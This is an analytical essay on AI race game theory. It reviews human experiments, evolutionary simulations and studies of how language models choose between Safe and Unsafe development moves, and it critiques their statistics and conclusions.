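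Han and colleagues asked which strategies would spread in a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the prize is close and large, the answer depends on the risk of a setback and on how much faster Unsafe development is. If it is 1.5 times as fast, two Unsafe teams share the prize in two thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round as two Safe teams, before allowing for setbacks. Safe development is therefore better for the teams jointly once the risk exceeds about 33%. But a team that plays Unsafe against a Safe rival takes the whole prize, which keeps Unsafe play dominant until the risk reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the population drifts towards Unsafe play even though its members would do better if they all played Safe.

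Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrain unsafe development only in that middle range, and that restrictions below it would reduce welfare. This conclusion depends heavily on their measure of welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers and leaves out customers, bystanders and everyone else.

### The rules of the two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han kept the main parts of this race and made it short enough for people to play. Two companies move at the same time in every round. Safe takes a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. The moves also earn points straight away:

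| Own move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (1 step) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe (1.5 steps) | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from a market worth 4 points a round, which the companies share in proportion to their speed, and a deduction of 1 point for playing Safe. Two Safe companies each get 2 points and lose 1. If only one plays Unsafe, it gets 1.5/2.5 of the market, or 2.4 points, while the Safe company gets 1.6 and loses 1. Whichever move the rival makes, playing Unsafe instead of Safe adds 1.4 points to a company's own total and takes 0.4 from the rival's.

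The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company that has taken the most steps wins 100 points, and the companies get 50 each if they tie.

A company that wins or ties for first then faces a private risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything it has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is the company's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, which is fixed for the whole race.

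In one possible nine-round race with a 60% cap, company A plays Unsafe six times and company B three times. A advances 12 steps and B 10.5, so A wins. A's round payoffs total 16.2 points, or 116.2 with the prize. Its risk of a setback is 60% × 6/9, or 40%, so its expected payoff is 69.7 points. B keeps its 10.8 points for certain, because the losing company never faces a setback, however many Unsafe moves it made. If A has a setback, neither company gets the prize.

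### When is the race a dilemma?

Within a single round, the payoffs form the Deadlock game, so two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones. Only the private risk can make mutual Unsafe play worse than mutual Safe play. Over an average race, two players who always choose Safe each get 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. Two who always choose Unsafe each get 68 × (1 − cap). The amounts are equal at a cap of 13.2%, and below that both players are better off if both always choose Unsafe.

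A higher cap also reduces what a player gains by racing against a Safe rival. If each player had to choose one move for the whole race, the incentives would pass through several of the classic games:

| Cap | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
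| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma for caps from 13.2% to about 51.5%. Above that, Safe is the best reply to a player who is always Safe. None of the three caps that Fernández Domingos and Han used falls in the prisoner's dilemma range.

Real players can change their move every round, however, and this makes a large difference. The following figures are not in Fernández Domingos and Han's paper but follow directly from its rules. In a race that happens to last nine rounds, with a 90% cap, a single Unsafe move carries a risk of only 10%. Against a rival who is Safe throughout, it puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. The player can expect 110.4 × 0.9, or 99.4 points, and the rival gets 8.6. If both make one Unsafe move in the same round, they tie again, and each can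 expect 60 × 0.9, or 54 points.

| Cap | Neither makes an Unsafe move | Both make one | Only this player makes one | Only the rival makes one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 59.3 | 109.2 | 8.6 |
| 60% | 59 | 56.0 | 103.0 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 8.6 |

At caps of 60% and 90%, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma with a very strong temptation to defect. The cap penalises playing Unsafe all the time, so it barely deters a player who needs only half a step.

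The temptation to add another Unsafe move also returns after each increase. At the 90% cap, if both players have planned one Unsafe move, adding a second raises a player's expected total from 54 to 89.1. Planning one more than the rival remains the better choice until both play Unsafe in eight of the nine rounds, where each can expect only 13.4 points. A player then does better by dropping to seven, which loses the race but keeps 15.6 points for certain.

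This assumes that the rival follows a fixed plan. In the game, the rival sees who is ahead after every round and can catch up by playing Unsafe in the next one. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, steady Safe play therefore depends on each player expecting the other to answer an Unsafe move with Unsafe play.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others timed out or failed a comprehension test. The participants played companies racing for "technological supremacy" and chose between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. After each round they saw both players' moves, points, progress and risk. The 100-point prize was worth only £2.

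Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The researchers used this choice to measure each person's willingness to take risks.

The researchers preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected more Safe play at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and people's appetite for risk to predict their Unsafe moves. Both predictions failed. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe in 55.8% of decisions at the 60% cap and 56.4% at the 90% cap. Their choice of gamble had no clear relationship with how they raced.

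Playing this way lowered the players' expected scores. If two players each make five Unsafe moves in nine rounds at the 90% cap, each can expect 32 points, compared with 59 each if both always play Safe.

The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing that many people opened with Unsafe. The Unsafe rate under this cap was 64.0%, and the difference from the higher caps is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the 10% group also played later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After controlling for nationality and other personal characteristics, the cap had no significant effect on play after the first round. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people adjusted to the size of the risk.

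What did seem to matter was the course of the race. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at 2,888 decisions and estimated how the odds of an Unsafe move changed with what had happened before. In the version of their analysis that treats each factor separately, a coefficient of zero means no association, and a coefficient of 0.83 means that the odds are 2.3 times as high:

| What came before | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Evidence |
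|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.832 | 2.3 | Strong (p < 0.001) |
| Player's first move was Unsafe | 0.207 | 1.2 | Weak (p < 0.1) |
| Player was one step further ahead | 0.065 | 1.07 | None |
| Player's own last move was Unsafe | 0.007 | 1.0 | None |

Position appears to have no effect here, contrary to the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. That claim rests on a fuller version of the analysis, in which the effect of position can depend on the previous moves. If both players have just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cuts a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), so players who are behind are more likely to switch to Unsafe.

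In the other cases, the published coefficients add up to a different effect of being ahead. The effect is close to zero (−0.078) after a player's own Safe move and a rival's Unsafe one. After a player's own Unsafe move, it is positive, at 0.170 if the rival played Safe and 0.205 if the rival played Unsafe. So players who had just raced were, if anything, more likely to race again when ahead. A more accurate title would have limited the effect to players who had just played Safe.

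The influence of the rival's last move is better supported, but it also depends on the method. The preregistered form of analysis gives each pair of players its own baseline level of Unsafe play. With these baselines, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move after a player's own Safe move is 0.282, just short of significance (p = 0.057), compared with 0.640 in the fuller version of the other analysis. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs in how often they played Unsafe throughout.

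All these effects come from exploratory analysis that the researchers chose after their predictions failed, and they say the coefficients show associations, not causes. Together, the factors explain very little of the variation in people's choices. A new experiment with the effect of the rival's last move preregistered as its main prediction would be a fairer test, especially if a scripted rival played Unsafe in randomly chosen rounds.

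### The evolutionary benchmark

To see what the incentives alone would favour, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who use four strategies:

- Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their move.
- Conditionally Safe plays tit-for-tat.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe also copies the rival's last move, but it starts with Unsafe.

Players in the simulation compare their expected points and sometimes switch strategy. If strategy A earns *f*<sub>A</sub> and strategy B earns *f*<sub>B</sub>, a player who uses B switches to A with probability 1 / (1 + exp[−β(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)]). β sets how strongly the difference in points affects this probability. With β = 2, players nearly always copy a strategy that earns 5 points more. Occasionally a player also picks a strategy at random, which prevents any strategy from disappearing for good.

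With β = 2, the population mostly settles on Always Unsafe if the cap is below 20%, on the strategy that opens with Unsafe if it is between 20% and 60%, and on Conditionally Safe if it is above 60%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which uses the simulation as a benchmark for language models, reports the resulting rates of Unsafe play as 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three caps. The first two rates are similar because two players who open with Unsafe and then copy each other never switch to Safe.

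A short calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. If one player starts with Unsafe, the other starts with Safe, and both then copy each other's last move, they swap moves every round. The player who opened with Unsafe is therefore half a step ahead after odd rounds and level after even ones. At the 90% cap, that player can expect 57.2 points if the race ends after nine rounds and 35.8 if it ends after ten. Both scores are below the 59 points that two Safe players get over nine rounds, so opening with Unsafe against a player who copies is worse than playing Safe. At the 60% cap, the expected scores rise to 76.3 and 45.5, and the average over all race lengths is roughly 62. Opening with Unsafe is then slightly better, and the population shifts towards it.

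At high risk, the simulation partly rewards players for letting someone else win, so Conditionally Safe also does well against a rival who is always Unsafe. After opening with Safe, it stays exactly half a step behind, so it loses the race and never faces a setback. Over nine rounds it collects 16.6 points for certain, whereas matching the rival from the start would give an expected 6.8.

Always Safe does badly at every cap, because a rival can take the prize with one Unsafe move. A model that played Safe whatever its rival did would therefore not be following the strategy that the benchmark favours, even at the 90% cap. Its overall rate there might look right, because the two strategies differ only when the rival plays Unsafe.

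The benchmark's rate of Unsafe play falls by 96 percentage points between the 60% and 90% caps, but the rate among people hardly changed. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the human results only by lowering β to 0.01 and adding more random switching. With β that low, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 points more copies it just 62% of the time. They regard the fit as support for their four strategies, but the support is weak because they introduced the Unsafe opening after seeing people use it, and with so much noise in the simulation, many other sets of strategies might fit about as well.

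### Three to five players

With more than two companies, there is no single rival to look up in a payoff table. Pham and colleagues use a rule from Han and colleagues that depends only on how many companies choose each move. If *k* of *N* companies play Safe in a round, each company earns

Safe: 4 / (*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)) − 1

Unsafe: 1.5 × 4 / (*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)).

With two companies, this reproduces the original payoffs. The speeds, the uncertain ending and the private risk stay the same, and companies that tie for first share the 100 points.

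Adding players also changes what the moves are worth, because more companies divide the same market and the same prize while each still pays a full point to play Safe:

| Players | Round payoff, all Safe | Round payoff, all Unsafe | Nine rounds, all Safe | Nine rounds, all Unsafe, before risk | Cap above which all Safe is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 59.0 | 68.0 | 13.2% |
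| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 36.3 | 45.3 | 19.9% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 26.5% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 18.2 | 27.2 | 33.1% |

When five companies all play Safe, they lose points in every round and can gain only from their share of the prize. A 30% cap makes it a mistake for all companies to play Unsafe when there are two, three or four of them, but not when there are five.

The reward for playing Unsafe while everyone else plays Safe also grows with more rivals. At the 90% cap, one Unsafe move in nine rounds raises a player's expected total from 59 to 99.4 against one Safe rival, and from 18.2 to 89.5 against four. In Han and colleagues' version of the race, going from two teams to five raises the risk at which Safe strategies take over from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe team. So if players choose Unsafe more often in bigger groups, they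 may just be responding to different payoffs. To isolate the effect of having more rivals, an experimenter would have to enlarge the market and the prize along with the group.

### What the race leaves out

The most important omission is harm to others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster harms every team equally, but in this race a setback hurts only the winner. A player who takes a 90% risk is gambling with its own points, which may be foolish but isn't antisocial, so its Unsafe moves can't show whether it would endanger anyone else. Han and colleagues tested a version in which setbacks also reduced Safe rivals' earnings, and this hardly changed their results when the prize was close, though that version still left out everyone outside the race.

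Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add to the danger, but this standard conclusion can reverse when the danger is shared. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses a race in which unsafe activity threatens the survival of all players once it passes a threshold that nobody knows. In that model, the big increase in danger comes from adding a second competitor, and further competitors make everyone less reckless.

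There is also no regulator. In Han and colleagues' game, unsafe teams could be caught in each round and lose that round's earnings, but Fernández Domingos and Han dropped this rule. The players can't talk, sign an agreement, inspect each other, merge or choose how much to invest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let market size and company resources affect the choice between speed and safety. They find that above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

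Finally, the companies are equally capable, and each can see exactly how far the other has got, whereas real developers have to guess. *Information Hazards in AI Races* compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. It finds that a company may cut corners if it discovers a close competitor, or give up if it discovers it is far behind. It also finds that races are generally more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The experiment's race is an extreme case, since a lead of half a step is enough to win all 100 points.

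## What do language models do in AI race games?

Language models play the AI race game very differently from one another. In an August 2026 study, Pham and colleagues ran the two-player race with seven models. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% for people. Some models hardly reacted to the size of the private risk, while one switched from almost always choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing Safe as the risk rose. It is less clear how well any of them understood the race, because the researchers tested comprehension only in a small model that was not among the seven.

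### Can a model follow the race?

A model can play a complete race without understanding it, because the program keeps the score and the model only has to return one of two moves. The race can look normal even if the model has lost track of it.

Pham and colleagues therefore wrote 41 questions about the race and asked them in several forms. They collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

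| What the question required | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a new move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen got the rules right but couldn't apply them over several rounds. Any player who weighs speed against risk has to work out its position and its risk of a setback every round. For example, a player that has made one Unsafe move in four rounds is at 4.5 steps. Another Unsafe move takes it to 6 steps and raises its share of Unsafe moves from 1/4 to 2/5. With a 60% cap, its risk of a setback rises from 15% to 24%.

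Poor arithmetic explains only some of the errors. When the researchers included the verified result of a calculation in the question, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6%, so Qwen still got about a quarter wrong. Rewording the questions mattered less: it changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but only three of those changes turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check that a model understands the game before they interpret its play as strategy. This is a good rule, but they did not apply it to the seven models whose play takes up most of their paper. Those models may well understand the race better than Qwen does. Until someone gives them the same comprehension questions, their Unsafe rates only describe how they played under one prompt, and any explanation of that play is a guess.

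### The same race, presented differently

The researchers tested whether Qwen plays differently when its prompt includes a summary of the current round's payoffs, which a player who understood the race would have little use for. This "decision card" listed the player's immediate points, progress and private risk for each of the four combinations of moves. Qwen played 30 races with the card and 30 without it, making 558 decisions in each set.

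The Unsafe rate was 60.8% with the card and 52.0% without it, while the average payoff hardly changed (42.2 points with the card and 42.8 without). The 95% intervals for the two rates overlap, so the true effect may be small. Only two of the 60 first-round choices (3.3%) differed. Most of the difference appeared in later rounds, after earlier moves had made the races diverge. If the effect is real, it may be because the card shows that Unsafe earns 1.4 points more in the current round whatever the rival does. The prize and most of the risk come later.

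In another test, the researchers presented the race as eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Qwen played 768 of these races. It never chose Unsafe in the technology story at any cap, and its rate of Unsafe choices in the other stories ranged from 0% to about 33%. Qwen had chosen Unsafe about half the time under the standard prompt of the card test.

The effect of the stories also depended on which letter meant Safe. When P meant Safe, play in six of the stories differed from play in a plain, abstract version, but when Q meant Safe, play differed in none of them. A strong preference for one letter could produce this result by hiding the effect of the story under one of the two labellings.

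The largest difference between a story and the abstract version was 34.0 percentage points in live races. When the researchers replayed saved moments from races, asking for a new move each time without letting it affect what followed, the largest difference was 16.7 points. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap like this if small effects of wording build up as each move changes the next prompt.

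These tests have two flaws. The researchers switched the meaning of the letters from one repetition to the next and did not test both meanings under matched conditions, so the effect of the letters can't be fully separated from the effect of the repetition. More seriously, Qwen failed the comprehension test for this version of the race. It updated the state correctly 12.5% of the time and worked out the final result correctly 17.2% of the time. The results therefore show how wording changes the answers of a model that can't follow the race, and they provide little evidence of how a more capable model would respond.

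### Knowing and acting

Passing a comprehension test would not guarantee sensible play either. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied how a model gets from its observations to its moves. They had three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play repeated two-player games with random payoffs. The opponent chose between two moves at random, with probabilities that stayed fixed throughout the game.

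Sobotka and colleagues used a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the language model's internal activations just before each move. They also asked the language model for its own estimate in words. They did the same for other hidden information, including opponents' cards in a poker game and the identity of a secret player in a word game. In four of the five cases, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the language model's answers, a difference they call an observation-belief gap.

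They also found a gap between the model's beliefs and its actions. In about 95% of the random-payoff games, choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's play. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random moves.

These gaps make Qwen's poor results in the race harder to interpret. Its activations may have held more information than its answers showed, in which case the test understated what was available to it when it moved. But if models often fail to use the information they have, better answers might not have led to better moves.

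The evidence for the belief-action gap has two weaknesses. First, estimating the opponent's probabilities takes little more than counting past moves, and a simple formula applied to the list of moves did almost as well as the probe. The probe's estimate may therefore not be a "belief" the model ever formed. This objection is weaker against the finding that models also failed to act on the estimates they gave in words. Second, the prompt stated that players might adapt their strategies. This could have given the model a reason to pass up the best move for the current round, although the opponent never adapted.

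The letters used as labels also affected play. Llama often gave the best move a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Llama favoured A even when B was listed first. Neutral labels avoid loaded words but can introduce their own bias, which is a reason for caution about the P and Q version of the race.

Newer models did better. GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its expected payoff by playing the best reply to its own stated estimate in only 8.5% of games with two moves, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly lost the preference for particular letters. The AI race has only two moves, but a player must also keep track of positions, a growing risk and an uncertain ending, so a model that plays simple payoff tables well may not handle the race well.

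### How often models choose Unsafe

In the main two-player comparison, each of the seven models played against copies of itself and was not told what sort of player to be. Pham and colleagues compared 60 trajectories per model with 340 from the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. The table below shows the average Unsafe rate over the first five rounds, and then the rate at each cap for the five models with published breakdowns. The rates by cap cover whole races for the models but exclude the first round for people.

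| Player | First five rounds | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | | | |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
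| Evolutionary benchmark | | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5-nano looks like the most cautious player, but it chose Safe about as often when the cap was 10% as when it was 90%. At 10%, two players do slightly better if both always play Unsafe, while at 90% racing is ruinous. Its low average rate of Unsafe play therefore can't come from weighing the risk. It could come from a bias toward the word "Safe". Replacing the labels with neutral ones would test this.

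Google's Gemini models play Unsafe less often when the risk is higher, but they don't cut back enough to protect their scores. At the 90% cap, two copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite might each play Unsafe in 70% of rounds and tie. Each could then expect about 24 points over nine rounds, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

Pham and colleagues report a very strong statistical result (χ² = 354.7, with 10 degrees of freedom) as evidence that the five language models respond differently to risk. But the 10 degrees of freedom come from comparing a model of the data in which risk has no effect with one in which it has a separate effect on each language model. That test could give a large value even if all five responded to risk in exactly the same way. The rates in the table are better evidence, since some are flat and others fall steeply, although each comes from only ten races.

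### Claude Opus 5 and the meaning of 33%

Claude Opus 5's average Unsafe rate of 33% doesn't reflect its play at any single cap. It played Unsafe in essentially every decision at the 10% cap and in almost none at the 90% cap. Since the three caps count equally, the average implies that it also played Safe nearly all the time at the 60% cap.

The payoffs make sense of this pattern. These are the points that each of two identical players can expect over an average race:

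| Cap | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | What Claude Opus 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | Nearly always Unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | Nearly always Safe (implied by the average) |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | Nearly always Safe |

At each cap, Opus chose the move with the higher expected payoff if both players chose it. Its play at the 10% cap was not reckless, because the risk fell only on the players, and both could expect to gain slightly more by racing. An evaluator who counted every Unsafe move as a safety failure would have wrongly penalised Opus for this play.

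Pure self-interest doesn't explain the pattern so easily. When Fernández Domingos and Han reduced the race to four simple strategies, the equilibrium strategies at both the 10% and 60% caps were the ones that open with Unsafe. But Opus apparently opened with Safe at 60%. It may have given weight to the other player's points, or worked out that a similar opponent would make the same choice. It may also have followed a much cruder rule, such as treating 10% as a small number and 60% as a large one.

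Testing a cap of 20% or 30% would help separate these explanations. Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 54.4 points each at 20% and 47.6 at 30%, so a player comparing joint outcomes would already have switched to Safe, while one who simply regarded 20% as a small risk would still race. It would also help to have Opus play a rival that opens with Unsafe, because at the higher caps its own copies almost never gave it an Unsafe move to respond to.

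Pham and colleagues probably describe one of Opus's patterns of play incorrectly. They write that all of its trajectories belong to two patterns, both of which begin with mutual Safe play. If Opus had opened with Safe at the 10% cap and then switched to Unsafe, its average over five rounds would have been about 27%. The reported average is 33%, which fits a model that chose Unsafe from the start.

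### Why people show more patterns than models

To look beyond averages, the researchers grouped similar trajectories. For each of the first five rounds, they recorded the player's move, the rival's move and the player's lead at the start of the round, giving 15 numbers per trajectory. They then used HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds regions where many trajectories lie close together and leaves out isolated ones. It found eleven groups among the 760 trajectories and left 98 ungrouped.

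People appeared in all eleven groups, while most models appeared in only a few. GPT-5-nano had 95% of its trajectories in three groups, Claude Sonnet 5 had 93% in two, and Claude Opus 5 had all of its trajectories in two. GPT-5.4-nano's average was only two percentage points below the human average, but 52% of its trajectories fell in no group, so they didn't match any common type of human play.

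The paper's title, *Humans Are More Diverse*, is accurate for this sample, but the comparison favours people in three ways. The human trajectories come from 340 individuals, while each model's 60 come from repeated runs of one system. People supplied 45% of all trajectories, so they strongly influenced where the method found dense groups. People also played against rivals who differed from them, while each model played only against copies of itself, which removes one source of variety. A better test would compare 60 human trajectories with 60 drawn from a mixture of models playing one another.

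These results still matter for anyone who wants to use a model in place of human participants. Running GPT-5-nano hundreds of times would give a precise estimate of one narrow way of playing but miss most of the range of human behaviour.

The researchers also tested whether they could identify who was playing from the first five rounds. A small decision tree, which sorts trajectories using a series of simple tests, identified the right population 38.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight populations. It correctly classified 96.7% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's trajectories but only 33.2% of the human ones. It also classified 31.7% of GPT-5-nano's trajectories as Claude Opus 5's. The two models can thus look alike in many races, even though one responds sharply to the cap and the other ignores it.

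Pham and colleagues report one similarity between people and models. Human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than human losers, and the difference for models was about 20 points. The rules guarantee a difference in this direction, so it isn't evidence of how people or models decide. Both players have the same number of rounds, and an Unsafe move adds half a step more than a Safe one, so whoever wins outright must have made more Unsafe moves.

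### What predicts the next Unsafe move

For each population, the researchers also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict moves after the first round. It used five facts: the player's last move, the rival's last move, the player's lead, the cap and the round number. They then calculated how much each fact contributed to the predictions.

The last column below gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for Safe and Unsafe moves. Guessing scores 0.50.

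| Player | Largest contribution | Share | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rival's last move | 48% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-nano | Lead | 44% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Lead | 33% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cap | 35% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cap | 40% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Rival's last move | 34% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rival's last move | 51% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rival's last move | 43% | 1.00 |

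The rival's last move contributed most to the predictions for people, which agrees with the human study, but those predictions were barely better than guessing, so its share is weak evidence. For GPT-5-nano, the predictions were no better than guessing, so the 44% share for its lead means little.

The cap determined almost everything Claude Opus 5 did. Both copies played Unsafe at the 10% cap and Safe at the 90% cap. As Pham and colleagues point out, the rival's last move was therefore just another sign of which cap applied. The forest predicted the model's moves perfectly but relied most on the rival's last move, which makes the model look like a reciprocator.

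They are less cautious about Claude Sonnet 5, which they describe as the only model to match the human ordering. Sonnet also played against copies of itself, so its apparent response to its rival's last move may partly reflect something else that both copies responded to. Testing it against a scripted rival that plays Unsafe in randomly chosen rounds would show whether it reciprocates. The existing data best support the modest conclusion that Opus and the two Gemini models with larger reactions adjust to the cap, while the two OpenAI models hardly do.

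### Three to five players

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the larger races, again against copies of themselves. The baseline tests comprised 180 races and 6,120 decisions:

| Players in the race | Unsafe rate, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe rate, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less likely to choose Unsafe as the group grew. This doesn't show whether competition makes models take more risks, because adding players also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often than it did with two players (54%), but the researchers ran no matched two-player races, so they can't attribute the increase to the extra rivals.

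The cap again made little difference. With five players, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 80.2% of the time at the 10% cap and 84.7% at the 90% cap. Under the rules at the 90% cap, five players who always choose Unsafe can each expect fewer than 3 points over nine rounds, compared with 18.2 if they all choose Safe, so the model's high rate of Unsafe choices there is hard to see as a calculated gamble.

The researchers also asked whether a player's position mattered, and compared the results under different persona prompts. These prompts described the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. For GPT-5-nano, the Unsafe rates were as follows:

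| Persona prompt | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Cautious (levels 1–2) | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Intermediate (levels 3–4) | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Risk-seeking (levels 5–6) | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

Without a persona, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, which fits the idea that falling behind drives risk-taking. With a risk-seeking persona, players who were ahead chose it more often. This could be a selection effect, so it does not show that the persona changes how the model reacts to being ahead. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe 80% of the time and another 20%, and neither responds to position. The first will soon be ahead, so leaders will choose Unsafe more often even though being ahead does not affect either player's choices.

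Pham and colleagues use this argument to explain the reversal under the bolder personas. Some of the reversal could also come from their treatment of ties, because they count every player tied for the lead as a leader. If nobody in a race plays Unsafe, all the players are leaders in every round, which lowers the leaders' rate. If everybody always plays Unsafe, they are also all leaders, which raises it. GPT-5-nano's results could therefore reverse even if position had no effect on the model's choices. Giving a randomly chosen player a half-step head start would be a simple way to test this.

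GPT-5.4-nano's position in the race made almost no difference to how often it chose Unsafe. Players in the lead chose Unsafe 3.3% of the time with a cautious persona and 99.3% of the time with a risk-seeking one, and the few who fell behind chose it at similar rates.

### Telling a model what sort of player to be

The researchers tested all six persona levels on seven models, including two more from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Going from the most cautious level to the most risk-seeking raised the Unsafe rate by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points:

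| Model | Increase in Unsafe rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

By contrast, people's average Unsafe rates stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had picked before the race.

The gamble measured each person's risk preference, whereas the persona was an instruction that the model mostly followed, so this contrast doesn't mean that models have stronger risk preferences than people. In a comparable experiment, people asked to play as a cautious or a daring executive would probably change their choices a great deal too.

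The size of the persona effect weakens any ranking of models by their default play. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest Unsafe rate of the seven models with the most cautious persona, and came within 1.3 points of the highest with the most risk-seeking one. Companies normally give a deployed model instructions about its role, so its default rate may be a poor guide to how it would act. How strongly the model follows such instructions may be what carries over from one prompt to the next.

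### Simulations with regulators, users and investors

Unlike the two-player race, the three-player game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) includes a regulator. A user decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer decides whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. In some games GPT-4o played all three parts, and in others Mistral Large did.

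The developer earns 4 points if the user adopts the product. It loses 0.5 points if it follows the rules, or 1.5 if it breaks them and the regulator enforces them. If the user will adopt the product, the developer therefore does better by complying when the chance of enforcement is above one in three. The regulator also earns 4 points from adoption, and loses either 0.5 or 5 points when it enforces the rules. It gets an extra reward for catching an unsafe developer, and the researchers varied the size of this reward.

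If the user trusts unconditionally, the regulator wastes money by enforcing the rules on a compliant developer. But once the regulator stops enforcing them, the developer saves money by breaking them. The researchers compared this with conditional trust, in which the user adopts the product only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcement. A lenient regulator then earns nothing, while one that enforces the rules on a compliant developer nets 3.5 points if enforcement is cheap but loses 1 point if it is expensive. Conditional trust therefore gives the regulator a reason to enforce the rules only when enforcement is cheap.

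In one-shot games, the two models reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways. GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. Mistral Large mostly chose trust and compliance when trust was unconditional, but shifted to distrust, unsafe development and lax regulation when trust was conditional. The payoffs can't explain all of Mistral's behaviour. In some games, even an unsafe product gave the user 0.8 points, so conditional trust could never leave the user worse off than refusing the product, yet Mistral still tended to refuse when it played the user.

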